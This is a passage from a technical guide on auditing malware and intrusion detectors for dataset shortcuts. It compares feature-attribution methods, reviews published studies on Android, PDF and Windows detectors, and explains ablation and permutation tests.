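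Neither figure reflects an attribution's sign, which shows whether the feature counted for or against a malware verdict. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applied five explanation methods to one classifier's output for a single Android app. LEMNA and SHAP shared two of their top five features, the permissions to read and to send text messages, but LEMNA treated both as evidence of malware and SHAP treated both as evidence against it. An auditor should therefore treat a feature as shared only if it has the same sign in both lists.

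### Six methods on four neural networks

Warnecke and colleagues applied gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP to four published systems, which they rebuilt and retrained:

- Drebin+ classifies Android apps by features such as the permissions they request and suspicious API calls, which are calls to functions that Android provides. The dataset has 129,013 apps.
- Mimicus+ classifies PDF documents by 135 features. The dataset has 10,000 documents.
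- DAMD reads the raw bytecode of Android apps. The dataset has 2,123 apps.
- VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in short pieces of C and C++ code. The dataset has 39,757 pieces.

The rebuilt systems reached F1 scores between 0.819 and 0.994. The researchers removed a feature by setting it to zero, except in DAMD, where they replaced the instruction with one that does nothing. They compared the top ten features (the top 50 for DAMD) across three runs. The table gives averages over the four systems.

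| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

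Integrated gradients and LRP did best overall, but results varied widely between systems. On VulDeePecker, LIME (0.571) scored about the same as integrated gradients (0.574) on descriptive accuracy. On DAMD, only integrated gradients and LRP found features whose removal substantially changed the score. Their areas were about 0.50, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for the other four methods.

LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP had an overlap below 0.5 on every system, so more than half of the top features typically changed between runs. On DAMD the overlap was at most 0.04, or two features in 50. The small number of perturbed copies probably explains part of this. Warnecke and colleagues used only 500 for LIME and LEMNA, although some apps in DAMD have more than 500,000 instructions. Ten times as many copies would cut the random error by about two thirds.

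The same three methods often failed to explain benign Android apps at all. They fit a regression to the labels the detector gives perturbed copies of an app, so some copies have to get a different label from the original. In Drebin+ and DAMD, a few features make an app look malicious, while a great many make it look benign. Switching features off at random soon changes a malicious app's label to benign, but a benign app keeps its label. When every copy has the same label, the regression has nothing to fit and the attributions are zero. For one benign app, KernelSHAP returned only zeros, while plain gradients pointed to the touchscreen, the launcher entry and the internet permission.

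Warnecke and colleagues considered an explanation usable only if at least 5% of an app's altered copies received the opposite label. For Drebin+, 97% of malicious apps met this threshold but only 24% of benign ones did. For DAMD, the figures were 95% and 6%. The paper's text gives different figures for benign apps, about 32% and 3%. This gap is serious for a shortcut audit because a detector can also use an artifact to recognise benign software, and an empty explanation would not reveal it. Explaining the numerical score instead of the label may help, since the score can change even when the label does not.

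The researchers recommend integrated gradients or LRP, and LIME when the auditor can only see the detector's outputs. For the second case, they also tested training a second network on those outputs and explaining that network with LRP. The second network's top ten features overlapped with those of the original detector by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+.

The recommendation covers a narrow range of detectors. The networks had four to six layers, and the malware used to train the two Android systems dates from 2011 to 2014, according to the dates Fan and colleagues list for these collections. The poor result for SHAP was for KernelSHAP and does not apply to TreeSHAP, which does not sample. Neither recommended method can be used on the tree ensembles that many detectors use.

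### Later results on intrusion detectors

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 have not confirmed a single best method. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) trained a recurrent neural network to sort real alerts from a university's security centre into important and irrelevant ones. It classified more than 99% of test alerts correctly. They explained its decisions on 2,000 alerts with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which resembles LRP but passes back the difference from a reference input. To measure the attributions' accuracy, they neutralised random groups of features and correlated the fall in the network's output with the sum of each group's attributions. DeepLIFT scored 0.76, LIME 0.42, SHAP 0.40 and integrated gradients 0.18.

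Integrated gradients ranked first in the 2019 comparison, which used different networks and a different measure. The settings may matter as much as the method. The version of SHAP that Kalakoti and colleagues used extends DeepLIFT, yet it scored about half as much as DeepLIFT did.

Kalakoti and colleagues also checked whether each method gave high ranks to the five features that the centre's analysts considered important, and DeepLIFT again did best. A shortcut audit should not use this test, because if the detector relies on an artifact, an accurate attribution will differ from the analysts' choices and score lower as a result.

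El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) found a third ranking of the methods in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, using four public datasets of network traffic. They replaced top-ranked features with their averages and correlated the attributions with the change in a neural network's output. The average correlation across the datasets was 0.63 for SHAP, 0.57 for integrated gradients, 0.51 for DeepLIFT and 0.28 for LIME. Because the published rankings differ, an auditor can't use them to pick a method and has to measure its accuracy on the detector being audited.

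Papers also use the same term for different measurements. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) adopts the criteria of the 2019 comparison but defines descriptive accuracy as the loss in performance when the top features are missing from training as well as testing. This is a retraining ablation, so the result also depends on whether other features can replace the missing ones. "Stability" has several meanings too. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses it to mean that alerts from the same type of attack get similar attributions.

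In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) tested whether attributions stay stable when the input changes slightly. The detectors were tree models trained on Internet-of-Things traffic with 39 features, and their attributions were computed with TreeSHAP. Tolay took 100 flows, half of them attacks, slightly altered nine continuous features, and counted only the altered flows that kept their predicted class with nearly the same confidence. The average Jaccard index between the top five features before and after the change was 0.89 for a random forest, 0.87 for a single tree and 0.78 for XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. For XGBoost, the typical altered flow kept four of its top five features. These fairly good results suggest that an exact attribution method on a tree model gives rankings an auditor can use.

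Retraining the detector can change the ranking much more. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) trained decision trees, linear models and small neural networks on two datasets of denial-of-service traffic, using different random seeds. On one dataset, the same two features ranked highest for every decision tree. On the other, the top three features changed with the seed and the attribution method, although the trees classified almost every flow correctly.

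Subasi and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that such explanations have little practical value. A new seed produces a new model, and two equally good models can rely on different features, so each ranking may be accurate for its own model. An audit of a deployed detector requires the ranking for that detector, and an audit of a dataset requires rankings from several models.

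Studies of disagreement between attribution methods also mix up its causes. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of model-and-method combinations on each dataset. The average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some pairs involve different models, so these averages overstate how much the methods themselves disagree. But on one dataset, LIME and SHAP disagreed even when applied to the same neural network, with a correlation of −0.14.

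*Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME with a formal method, which finds a minimal set of features that provably determines a prediction. On a public intrusion dataset, the average rank correlation with the formal method was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. These figures understate the agreement because the formal method ties all its chosen features for first place and all the others for second, so a full ranking can't match it exactly. If the formal method chose ten of 80 features, a SHAP ranking with the same ten at the top would still score only about 0.57.

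### Perfect repeatability is not accuracy

A deterministic method gets a stability of 1.0 whether or not its attributions are accurate. For example, the misleading zero gradient on a flattened score is the same in every run. Plain gradients had a stability of 1.0 on all four systems that Warnecke and colleagues tested, but on DAMD their descriptive accuracy was 0.858, against 0.499 for integrated gradients (lower is better). A sampling method also gives identical results if the software reuses the same random seed, so the auditor has to change the seed between runs.

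A sampling method's perfect repeatability score may result from how it draws its samples. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that standard LIME always returned the same top features in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they restricted the perturbed copies to flows that obey basic protocol rules, the average Jaccard index in those six cases fell from 1 to 0.575. The restriction affected both the sampling and the repair of invalid flows, so the experiment does not show which of the two lowered the index.

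An exact attribution method can also give the same values on every run and still mislead an auditor. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) added exact copies of 20 features to the data of a Windows malware detector. The original features lost about half of their SHAP attribution, although the detector performed as well as before. An auditor who ran SHAP repeatedly on the new detector could get the same halved values each time and underestimate how much the detector depended on the information in those features.

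### Descriptive accuracy is itself an ablation

Descriptive accuracy is test-time masking applied to one sample at a time, so it has the weaknesses of masking. One weakness is that it favors the removal order that lowers the score fastest, which may differ from the order of the attributions. The toy detector from the previous section has the score 0.6*p* + 0.3*pe* + 0.1*s*, and its Shapley values rank packing first (0.75), high entropy second (0.15) and the suspicious string last (0.10). Removing the features in that order takes the score from 1.0 to 0.1, then 0.1, then 0. Removing packing, then the string, then high entropy takes it to 0.1, then 0, then 0. The second order has better descriptive accuracy even though the string has a smaller Shapley value than high entropy, because high entropy has no effect once packing is removed.

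A more serious problem is that removing features can create impossible inputs, such as a flow whose largest packet is smaller than its average packet. The detector was not trained on such flows, so its score may fall because the input is strange rather than because useful information is missing. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove more generally that two detectors can agree on every valid flow and still get different accuracy scores for their attributions if the test uses invalid flows. In their experiments, restricting LIME's copies to valid flows reversed the sign of its accuracy score in five of 12 cases.

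The replacement value can also favour one attribution method. Integrated gradients computed against an all-zero baseline estimate the effect of setting features to zero, so they have an advantage in an ablation test that sets features to zero.

Sometimes the test does not distinguish between attribution methods. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a score that is lower when removing features changes a model's predictions more. For XGBoost, the score was about 0.62 whether the top 3 or top 82 features were removed, and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them. For a neural network with three features removed, the score was 0.84 for SHAP and 0.98 for LIME, which favours SHAP.

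### A short procedure

The numbers below are working rules, not established standards.

1. Draw about 100 samples of each class at random. With roughly 100 flows in all, Tolay's average Jaccard figures had a 95% margin of about 0.02.
2. Explain them and count the empty explanations in each class. If many benign samples come out empty, explain the numerical score or change the method.
3. For a method that samples, repeat the explanations ten times with different seeds, which gives 45 pairs of runs. Compute the average overlap of the top ten features, counting only those with the same sign, and compare it with the overlap expected by chance. If it is below 0.8, double the number of perturbed copies and try again. For an exact method, change the reference input or the background samples instead.
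4. Compute the same overlap for the ranking of each whole class, since the audit will mostly use that ranking. It is often steadier than the explanations of single samples.
5. Plot descriptive accuracy twice, once with zeros as the replacement and once with values from real benign samples. Add a curve for features removed in random order. A ranking that does not clearly beat the random order under both replacements is not worth interpreting.
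6. If the audit concerns the dataset and not one particular detector, train five models with different seeds and repeat the steps for each.

Running time depends heavily on the method. Ten runs on 200 samples would take about seven minutes with LIME and about 100 hours with LEMNA, at the speeds Warnecke and colleagues measured. Even for TreeSHAP alone, running time varies a lot with the model being explained. Tolay needed 1.5 seconds to explain 5,000 flows for XGBoost and 701 seconds for the random forest.

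When two attribution methods disagree, the auditor should first check that they explain the same output against the same reference input. Different references can reverse an attribution's sign, which alone may explain a case like the text-message permissions. If the disagreement remains, the auditor can change the disputed feature in a few dozen samples, using values that occur in real data, and see whether the score changes. If it clearly does, the detector uses the feature. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that the detector ignores the feature, because another feature may carry the same information.

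If the two methods rank the features differently, putting the top features of both on the suspect list is safer than averaging the rankings or choosing one, provided that both beat the random order. A feature left off the list may never be tested, and each extra one adds only one ablation. Averaging would hide the disagreement, and choosing the ranking that looks more sensible would favour rankings without shortcuts.

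## Reading the top-ranked features of malware detectors

A ranking that passes these checks lists the features that moved the detector's score, but an auditor can rarely tell from the names alone which of them are artifacts. A permission to send text messages or the string "QQSV" could separate the classes only because of how the dataset was assembled, even though the first sounds malicious and the second meaningless. The auditor has to find out how often each top feature occurs in benign and malicious files, and what in the file produces it.

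### The frequency table

1. Take the ten or so highest-ranked features for benign files and for malicious files, and keep the two lists apart.
2. For each feature, count the share of benign files (*b*) and of malicious files (*m*) in the training data that contain it. Almost every file has some value for a numerical feature such as entropy, so for these features count the files above a threshold or plot both distributions.
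3. Open a few files that contain the feature and locate it.
4. Ask whether malicious behaviour would produce it. If not, look for something in the collection that would, such as the source, the date or the software that made the file, and repeat the count within each source or year.

A feature belongs on the suspect list if step 4 suggests that it comes from how the files were collected and *b* and *m* clearly differ. With equally large classes, the best rule using one yes-or-no feature classifies (1 + |*m* − *b*|)/2 of the files correctly. This equals 50%, the same as random guessing, when *b* = *m*.

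In 2019, Warnecke and colleagues published such counts for Mimicus+, the PDF detector, whose dataset had 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious documents. They ranked the features with integrated gradients. The table shows some of the top features, and its last column applies the formula above.

| Feature | Counts towards | Benign documents | Malicious documents | Correct using this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
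| JavaScript elements | malicious | 6.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| Actions | malicious | 16.4% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
| Time zone in the creation date | malicious | 85.5% | 99.9% | 57.2% |
| Trailer sections | malicious | 89.3% | 97.7% | 54.2% |
| Average position of pages | malicious | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Fonts | benign | 98.4% | 20.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits in the title | benign | 68.6% | 4.8% | 81.9% |

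Malicious PDFs often use JavaScript to carry out their attack, so the JavaScript count is relevant to the task and not an artifact. It is still a fragile signal because an attacker can disguise the JavaScript or choose an attack that doesn't need it. In this dataset, 12% of the malicious documents had no JavaScript. An auditor should report this weakness separately from shortcuts, because collecting the data more carefully can remove a shortcut but can't stop attackers from leaving out JavaScript.

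PDF readers use a document's trailer to find its index of objects. Warnecke and colleagues see no connection to security and call the trailer count an artifact, along with a count of page boxes in US letter size. The trailer count probably differs because newer PDF software can store the same information in a compressed stream, so the feature may partly reflect which software wrote the document. The difference of 8.4 percentage points is too large to be chance in 10,000 documents. But the trailer alone classifies only 54.2% of documents correctly, so it can't explain much of the detector's 99.4% accuracy unless the detector combines it with other features.

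The average position of pages can't separate the classes, because the yes-or-no version of this feature is 1 in every document. It probably ranks high because the attribution method used an all-zero reference input. A feature that is always 1 acts like the constant term in a linear model, so training can put weight on it. With a real benign document as the reference, it would get no attribution.

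The features that count towards a benign verdict are harder to judge. A malicious PDF doesn't need readable text, so a missing font or title is a plausible side effect of an attack, but an attacker can easily add both. Another feature, capital letters in the title, has exactly the same frequencies as digits in the title, so after conversion to yes or no, both probably record only whether the document has a title.

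### Android apps from different stores

Arp and colleagues showed in their survey that the store an app came from can become an unintended artifact. Many researchers take their apps from AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps in the collection come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus scanners come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores the source will therefore get mostly Google Play apps in the benign class and mostly Chinese-market apps in the malicious class.

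To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets to the first and 1,000 from Google Play to the second. They then trained linear models on the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. Drebin uses permissions, function calls and web addresses, and Opseqs uses short sequences of program instructions.

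| Measure | Drebin, Chinese-market malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese-market malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

The Drebin model would miss 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps in the first dataset and 154 in the second. These misses lower accuracy only slightly because ten out of every eleven apps are benign.

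The web address play.google.com was among the five features that counted most towards the benign class. An app on Google Play has good reasons to contain this address, such as asking users for a rating, while an app written for a Chinese market has few. Being malicious would not stop an app from containing it. Arp and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to distinguish apps by their origin rather than by whether they were malicious.

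The attribution supports this conclusion better than the drop in recall does. Malware on Google Play has got past Google's screening, so it may be harder for any detector to recognise, and this may explain part of the drop. A more direct test would be to run the first model on benign apps from the same Chinese markets. If the model recognises the store, it should flag many of these apps as malware.

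### Features that match known malicious behaviour

Warnecke and colleagues examined Drebin+, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. Its top features for malicious apps included the permissions to send text messages and to read the phone's state, and a function that returns the SIM card's country. These features fit the malware of the time well. The FakeInstaller family, for example, made money by secretly sending messages to premium-rate numbers.

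For several benign apps, the top features were the touchscreen, the launcher entry (which makes an app appear in the phone's menu) and the internet permission. Warnecke and colleagues call this combination an artifact, but they also say that all three features are common in both benign apps and malware. A feature that is equally common in both classes can't separate them by itself. Some malware hides from the menu, so a missing launcher entry could be a genuine warning sign. An auditor would need exact counts of these features in each class, separately and in combination, before calling them an artifact.

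Warnecke and colleagues examined three well-known malware families with DAMD, a detector that reads an app's raw bytecode, and found that the attributions ranked malicious code highest. In every sample of the GoldDream family, the top-ranked instructions came from the function that intercepts text messages and calls and saves them to send to an outside server. In the other two families, they came from code that exploits the phone or installs the malware permanently.

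This is good evidence that the network used relevant code in these families. However, the top instructions were identical in all members of a family, so the network may have memorised each family's code. That would not help it recognise a new family. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that all four systems they tested relied on artifacts, but they do not name any artifacts for DAMD.

### Android apps from different years

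A feature can match known malicious behaviour and still rank highly because of an artifact in the dataset. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) studied datasets whose malware and benign apps come from different years. They list six published studies that used such datasets, nearly all with malware older than the benign apps. This happens because malware collections go out of date after their release, while researchers can download benign apps from Google Play at any time.

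Liu and colleagues drew apps from AndroZoo for every year from 2010 to 2020 and trained Drebin on five combinations of years, with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. They also looked up when Google added, removed or discouraged particular Android features. The table gives the share of apps in each class whose ten most important features include at least one of these.

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy | Added feature in top ten: malware / benign | Removed feature in top ten: malware / benign |
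|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% | 33% / 49% | 83% / 37% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% | 14% / 11% | 90% / 37% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% | 48% / 67% | 35% / 16% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% | 93% / 10% | 30% / 43% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% | 18% / 90% | 84% / 25% |

Accuracy was highest when the benign apps and the malware came from different years. Newly introduced features then dominated the top-ranked features for the newer class. One example is a component for showing Google's ads, added to Google Play services in 2013. Its average importance was 0.92 for benign apps when they were newer and 0.59 for malware when it was newer. In both cases, its importance was zero for the older class.

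Even when both classes covered all the years, 83% of malware but only 37% of benign apps had a removed feature in the top ten. So some of these features are probably genuine signs of malware, and Google may have restricted them because apps misused them. An auditor who had only the last row of the table could easily mistake the whole difference for an effect of the dates.

A plausible explanation for a feature's importance can be misleading. The function getDeviceId returns a phone's unique identifier, which malware often steals, so an analyst would probably accept the function as a genuine signal. Its average importance for malware was 0.44 when the malware was old and the benign apps were new, but −0.03 when the malware was new and the benign apps were old. Google had discouraged use of the function in 2017, so in the first case its presence was also a sign that an app was old.

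Liu and colleagues tested each of the two mismatched models on the dataset with the years reversed. Accuracy fell to 14% for the model trained on old malware and 10% for the one trained on new malware, below the 50% expected from guessing. The published figures imply that the first model found only 5% of the newer malware and raised false alarms on about 77% of the older benign apps. Changes in malware over the years could explain the missed malware but not the false alarms, so the model must have relied heavily on the apps' age.

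Removing the features that Google added or withdrew would probably not solve the problem. Other top features for 2010 malware and 2020 benign apps also mattered only when the benign apps were recent. XMal, a neural network that uses just 154 features, still reached 98% accuracy with old malware and new benign apps. Collecting malware and benign apps from the same years is the more reliable remedy.

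### The file header in MalConv

MalConv is a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program, so its features have no names and the auditor has to add up attributions over parts of the file. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues did this with integrated gradients, on a version that reads the first megabyte, in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019). They used an empty file as the reference input because MalConv, which represents it with a special padding value, scores it close to 0% malicious, whereas a file of zeros scored 20%.

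In an example malware file, large attributions fell on the headers at the start. Some fell on the DOS header, a 64-byte block kept for compatibility with MS-DOS. Windows uses only two of its values, a two-byte marker and the position of the real header. The other bytes do not affect how the program runs on Windows, so malicious behaviour would not explain their attributions.

The COFF and optional headers, which follow the DOS header, had the largest attributions of any part of the file. They tell Windows how to load the program, and unusual values in them can be a sign of packing or tampering, so high attribution to these headers is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than high attribution to the unused bytes of the DOS header. The paper's abstract states that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections, but its main text reports that the code section also had a large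 impact.

Demetrio and colleagues tested the finding by changing the 58 unused bytes of the DOS header in 60 malware files. They searched for the values that most lowered MalConv's malware score, and MalConv then classified 52 of the files as benign. Its output can therefore depend on bytes that have no function. Because the attack used specially chosen values, it does not show how much the detector relied on those bytes in ordinary files. Copying the header bytes of ordinary benign programs into the malware would test that more directly.

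In a 2025 follow-up, Perasso and colleagues measured how much of the attribution went to each part of the file in 210 malicious and 210 benign programs. They squared the attributions before adding them up, which gives more weight to the largest ones.

| Network and class | DOS header | Empty space between sections | Code section | Rest of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, benign | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
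| MalConv, malicious | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% | 32.7% |
| BBDNN, benign | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 8.9% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% | 30.8% |

The code section received about half of the attribution in both networks, which contradicts the claim that MalConv ignores code. The DOS header received 5% to 7%, which is still a lot for such a small part of the file. Perasso and colleagues did not measure the COFF and optional headers separately, so those headers' share is an unknown part of the last column.

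The high figures for empty space in benign files may partly reflect the choice of files. All the benign programs came from the system folder of one fresh Windows 11 installation, and Microsoft probably built them with similar tools. Step 4 of the procedure would repeat the measurement on benign programs from other companies.

### Packing, compiler output and certificates

A packed program looks different from an unpacked one whether or not it is malicious. If most of the malware in a dataset is packed and most of the benign software is not, a detector can learn to recognise packing. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, varied the share of packed benign files and checked which features ranked highest in Trustee, the tool that imitates a detector with a small decision tree. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tables of features, on six mixtures of about 8,800 Windows programs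 each, with five runs per mixture. All the malware was packed, and it made up half of every mixture.

| Mixture | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Correct using "packed means malicious" | Most frequent type of top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,396 | 0 | 100% | the string QQSV |
| 2 | 3,517 | 879 | 90% | certificate bytes |
| 3 | 2,637 | 1,758 | 80% | certificate bytes |
| 4 | 1,758 | 2,637 | 70% | certificate bytes |
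| 5 | 879 | 3,517 | 60% | certificate bytes |
| 6 | 0 | 4,396 | 50% | certificate bytes |

In the first mixture, QQSV was the top feature in four of the five runs. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign programs (69%) but in only about 8% of the packed malware. Mohammed and Zhang found the string in the files' code section. Its four letters are the text form of machine instructions that programs often run at the start of a function to save the contents of registers, the processor's small internal stores. Files with the string also carried a header typical of Microsoft's compiler. QQSV therefore reflects ordinary compiler output that packing hides, rather than malicious behaviour.

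The certificate bytes came from digital signatures, which software companies attach to their programs to prove who published them. One sequence marks a certificate as being for time-stamping, and another encodes the country "US". In one run of the third mixture, the time-stamping sequence occurred in 61% of unpacked benign programs, 67% of packed benign programs and 4% of malware. It was about equally common in packed and unpacked benign programs, so it can't have been a proxy for packing.

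Mohammed and Zhang treat the certificate bytes as artifacts, but whether they are depends on what the detector is for. A detector meant to recognise malicious code should not need them, but a signature is relevant to a detector meant to warn about untrustworthy files, since most malware authors can't easily get a valid one. Even then, the feature is fragile for the same reason as the JavaScript count. The detector only looks for certain bytes and does not check the signature, so an attacker could copy the bytes from a signed program.

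### How far the packing study's evidence goes

Tracing the features back to the files is the strongest part of the study. The rankings are not enough evidence for its broader claim that malware classifiers rely on such artifacts instead of behaviour.

In the first mixture, all the malware is packed and none of the benign programs are. Any feature that packing changes will therefore separate the classes, and no test on that mixture can distinguish a packing detector from a malware detector. The five runs add less evidence than they seem to, because they all used the same 4,396 benign programs, the only unpacked ones available. This is why the count for QQSV is 3,018 in every run.

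The switch from QQSV to certificate bytes may also be smaller than it looks. QQSV alone classifies about 80% of the first mixture correctly, and the time-stamping bytes would classify about 79% correctly if they were as common there as in the third mixture. A decision tree usually assigns most of the importance to its first split, so when two features are nearly tied, a slight change in the data can move one from the top of the ranking to out of the ranking entirely. TabNet itself might have used both features in both mixtures.

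Mohammed and Zhang ran no ablation. They also don't report fidelity for their trees, so it is unclear how closely the trees matched the detectors. They repeated the experiments with XGBoost to show that the results don't depend on the model. For the first mixture, though, the XGBoost table lists the same five top features as the TabNet table, with importances identical to three decimals. Two different models would almost never produce identical importances, so a copying error is more likely. For the other mixtures, the XGBoost results differ from TabNet's, but the top features are still mostly related to certificates.

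Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues ran some of the missing tests in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), the study that built the dataset Mohammed and Zhang later used. They trained a random forest on unpacked benign programs and packed malware, as in the first mixture. It raised false alarms on 2.64% of new unpacked benign programs and 23.40% of packed benign ones. Packing clearly affected the detector, but a detector that relied only on packing would have flagged nearly all the packed benign programs.

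The result was far more extreme when Aghakhani and colleagues did the packing themselves, using nine common tools. A detector trained without packed benign programs flagged 99.76% of such programs as malware. In another experiment, they packed the benign training files with four of the tools and the malware with the other five, then swapped the two groups of tools in the test set. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, so the detector had learned to recognise the tools. As with the Android dates, swapping the artifact between the classes gave much clearer evidence than a ranking could.

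Aghakhani and colleagues also traced important byte sequences to the headers of CAB archives, a Microsoft format common in installers. These sequences occurred in 39% of the benign programs and 4% of the malware in the original dataset. Most packing tools leave such headers intact, so a detector can use them to separate packed malware from packed benign programs without analyzing what their code does. This supports Mohammed and Zhang's general point with a different model and different features.

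Mohammed and Zhang's last experiment used XGBoost on EMBER, a public benchmark of Windows programs. It had three runs, each with a different top feature:

- one measure of byte entropy, with an importance of 1.00
- the import of GetDC, a Windows function for drawing on the screen, with an importance of 1.00
- the number of web addresses, with an importance of 0.77

They conclude that the classifier depends on a single feature at a time. But an importance of 1.00 means only that the surrogate tree used no other feature. If the trees had low fidelity, the results are weak evidence about the classifier, and the top feature may change only because the surrogate is unstable. If fidelity was high, several features must carry nearly the same information, and the tree could pick any of them. EMBER is not a fully independent check, because Aghakhani and colleagues had taken many of their programs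 from it.

Measuring each tree's fidelity on new files would separate these two explanations. A keep-only test, which trains a simple model on each of the three features alone, would also help. If GetDC by itself can't come close to the 95% accuracy that Mohammed and Zhang required of their XGBoost models, a tree that uses only GetDC can't faithfully describe one of those models.

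## Removing features, or keeping only the suspects, to test for a shortcut

There are several ways to ablate the features on the suspect list, and a feature can look essential in one and worthless in another.

The toy malware detector from the earlier sections gives each file a score of 0.6*p* + 0.3*pe* + 0.1*s*, where *p*, *e* and *s* are 1 if the file is packed, has high entropy or contains a suspicious string, respectively, and 0 otherwise. It raises an alarm above 0.5, so it flags every packed file and no others. Suppose that half of the test files are malicious, and that 90% of the malware and 10% of the benign files are packed. In both classes, *e* equals *p* in 95% of packed files and 95% of unpacked files. The string is equally common in both classes and unrelated to the other two features.

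| Design | What the auditor does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | runs the detector as it is | 90% |
| Test-time masking of *p* | sets *p* to 0 in every test file | 50% |
| Permutation of *p* | shuffles the values of *p* among the test files | 50% |
| Test-time masking of *e* | sets *e* to 0 in every test file | 90% |
| Retraining ablation of *p* | trains a new detector on *e* and *s* | 86% |
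| Retraining ablation of *e* | trains a new detector on *p* and *s* | 90% |
| Retraining ablation of *p* and *e* | trains a new detector on *s* | 50% |
| Keep-only test of *p* | trains a simple model on *p* | 90% |
| Keep-only test of *e* | trains a simple model on *e* | 86% |

Masking and permutation test the trained detector, which depends entirely on packing. Retraining and the keep-only test examine the data, which contain a good proxy for packing. High entropy alone scores 86% in the keep-only test, although the trained detector's alarms don't depend on entropy at all.

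Removing packing alone lowers a retrained detector's score by four points, and removing high entropy alone does not lower it, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. An auditor who removed one feature at a time and retrained would wrongly conclude that neither matters much. It is safer to also remove features in groups that share an origin, such as all fields of one header or all statistics computed from packet lengths. An auditor can also remove a growing set of features and record the score at each step, as *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) did with an intrusion detector. A sudden fall after several steps with little change suggests that the last of several proxies has been removed.

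### What to put in place of a removed feature

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so an auditor who masks a feature has to replace it with another value. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework and treats how a method removes features as one of three choices that define it. Two ablations that use different replacement values are likewise different tests.

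In the toy example, setting *p* to 0 makes the detector miss all malware, while setting it to 1 makes it flag every benign file. Accuracy is 50% either way because the classes are equally large. If only 10% of the files were malicious, the unmasked detector would still be right 90% of the time. Setting *p* to 0 would leave accuracy at 90%, even though the detector would no longer find any malware. Setting *p* to 1 would lower accuracy to 10%. The auditor should therefore report recall and false alarms separately and try at least two replacement values.

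Zero is a natural choice for a feature that records whether an item is present. For a numerical feature, the average is usually less extreme than zero, but it may still be a value that no real sample has. Permutation avoids choosing a constant by giving each sample the feature's value from another, randomly chosen sample. The importance of feature *j* is then the increase in the model's total loss:

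Σ [*L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ with *j* shuffled)) − *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ))]

where *L* measures how far the output is from the true label *y*ᵢ.

Shuffling a feature gives each sample a real value, but one that may never occur with the sample's other values. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. A flexible model has no training data for such combinations, so its errors on them can make a feature look more important than it is.

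In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) restrict the shuffling. They put every feature on a common bell-curve scale so that the new values stay within the observed range, then predict the feature being tested from all the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. The resulting importance measures only what the feature adds to the others, so a shortcut with a good proxy among them gets a low value. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch proved that restricted shuffling gives about the same answer as dropping the feature and retraining, up to a constant factor. Restricted shuffling therefore can't replace masking when the auditor wants to know what the existing detector uses.

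### Why retrain: the reasoning behind ROAR

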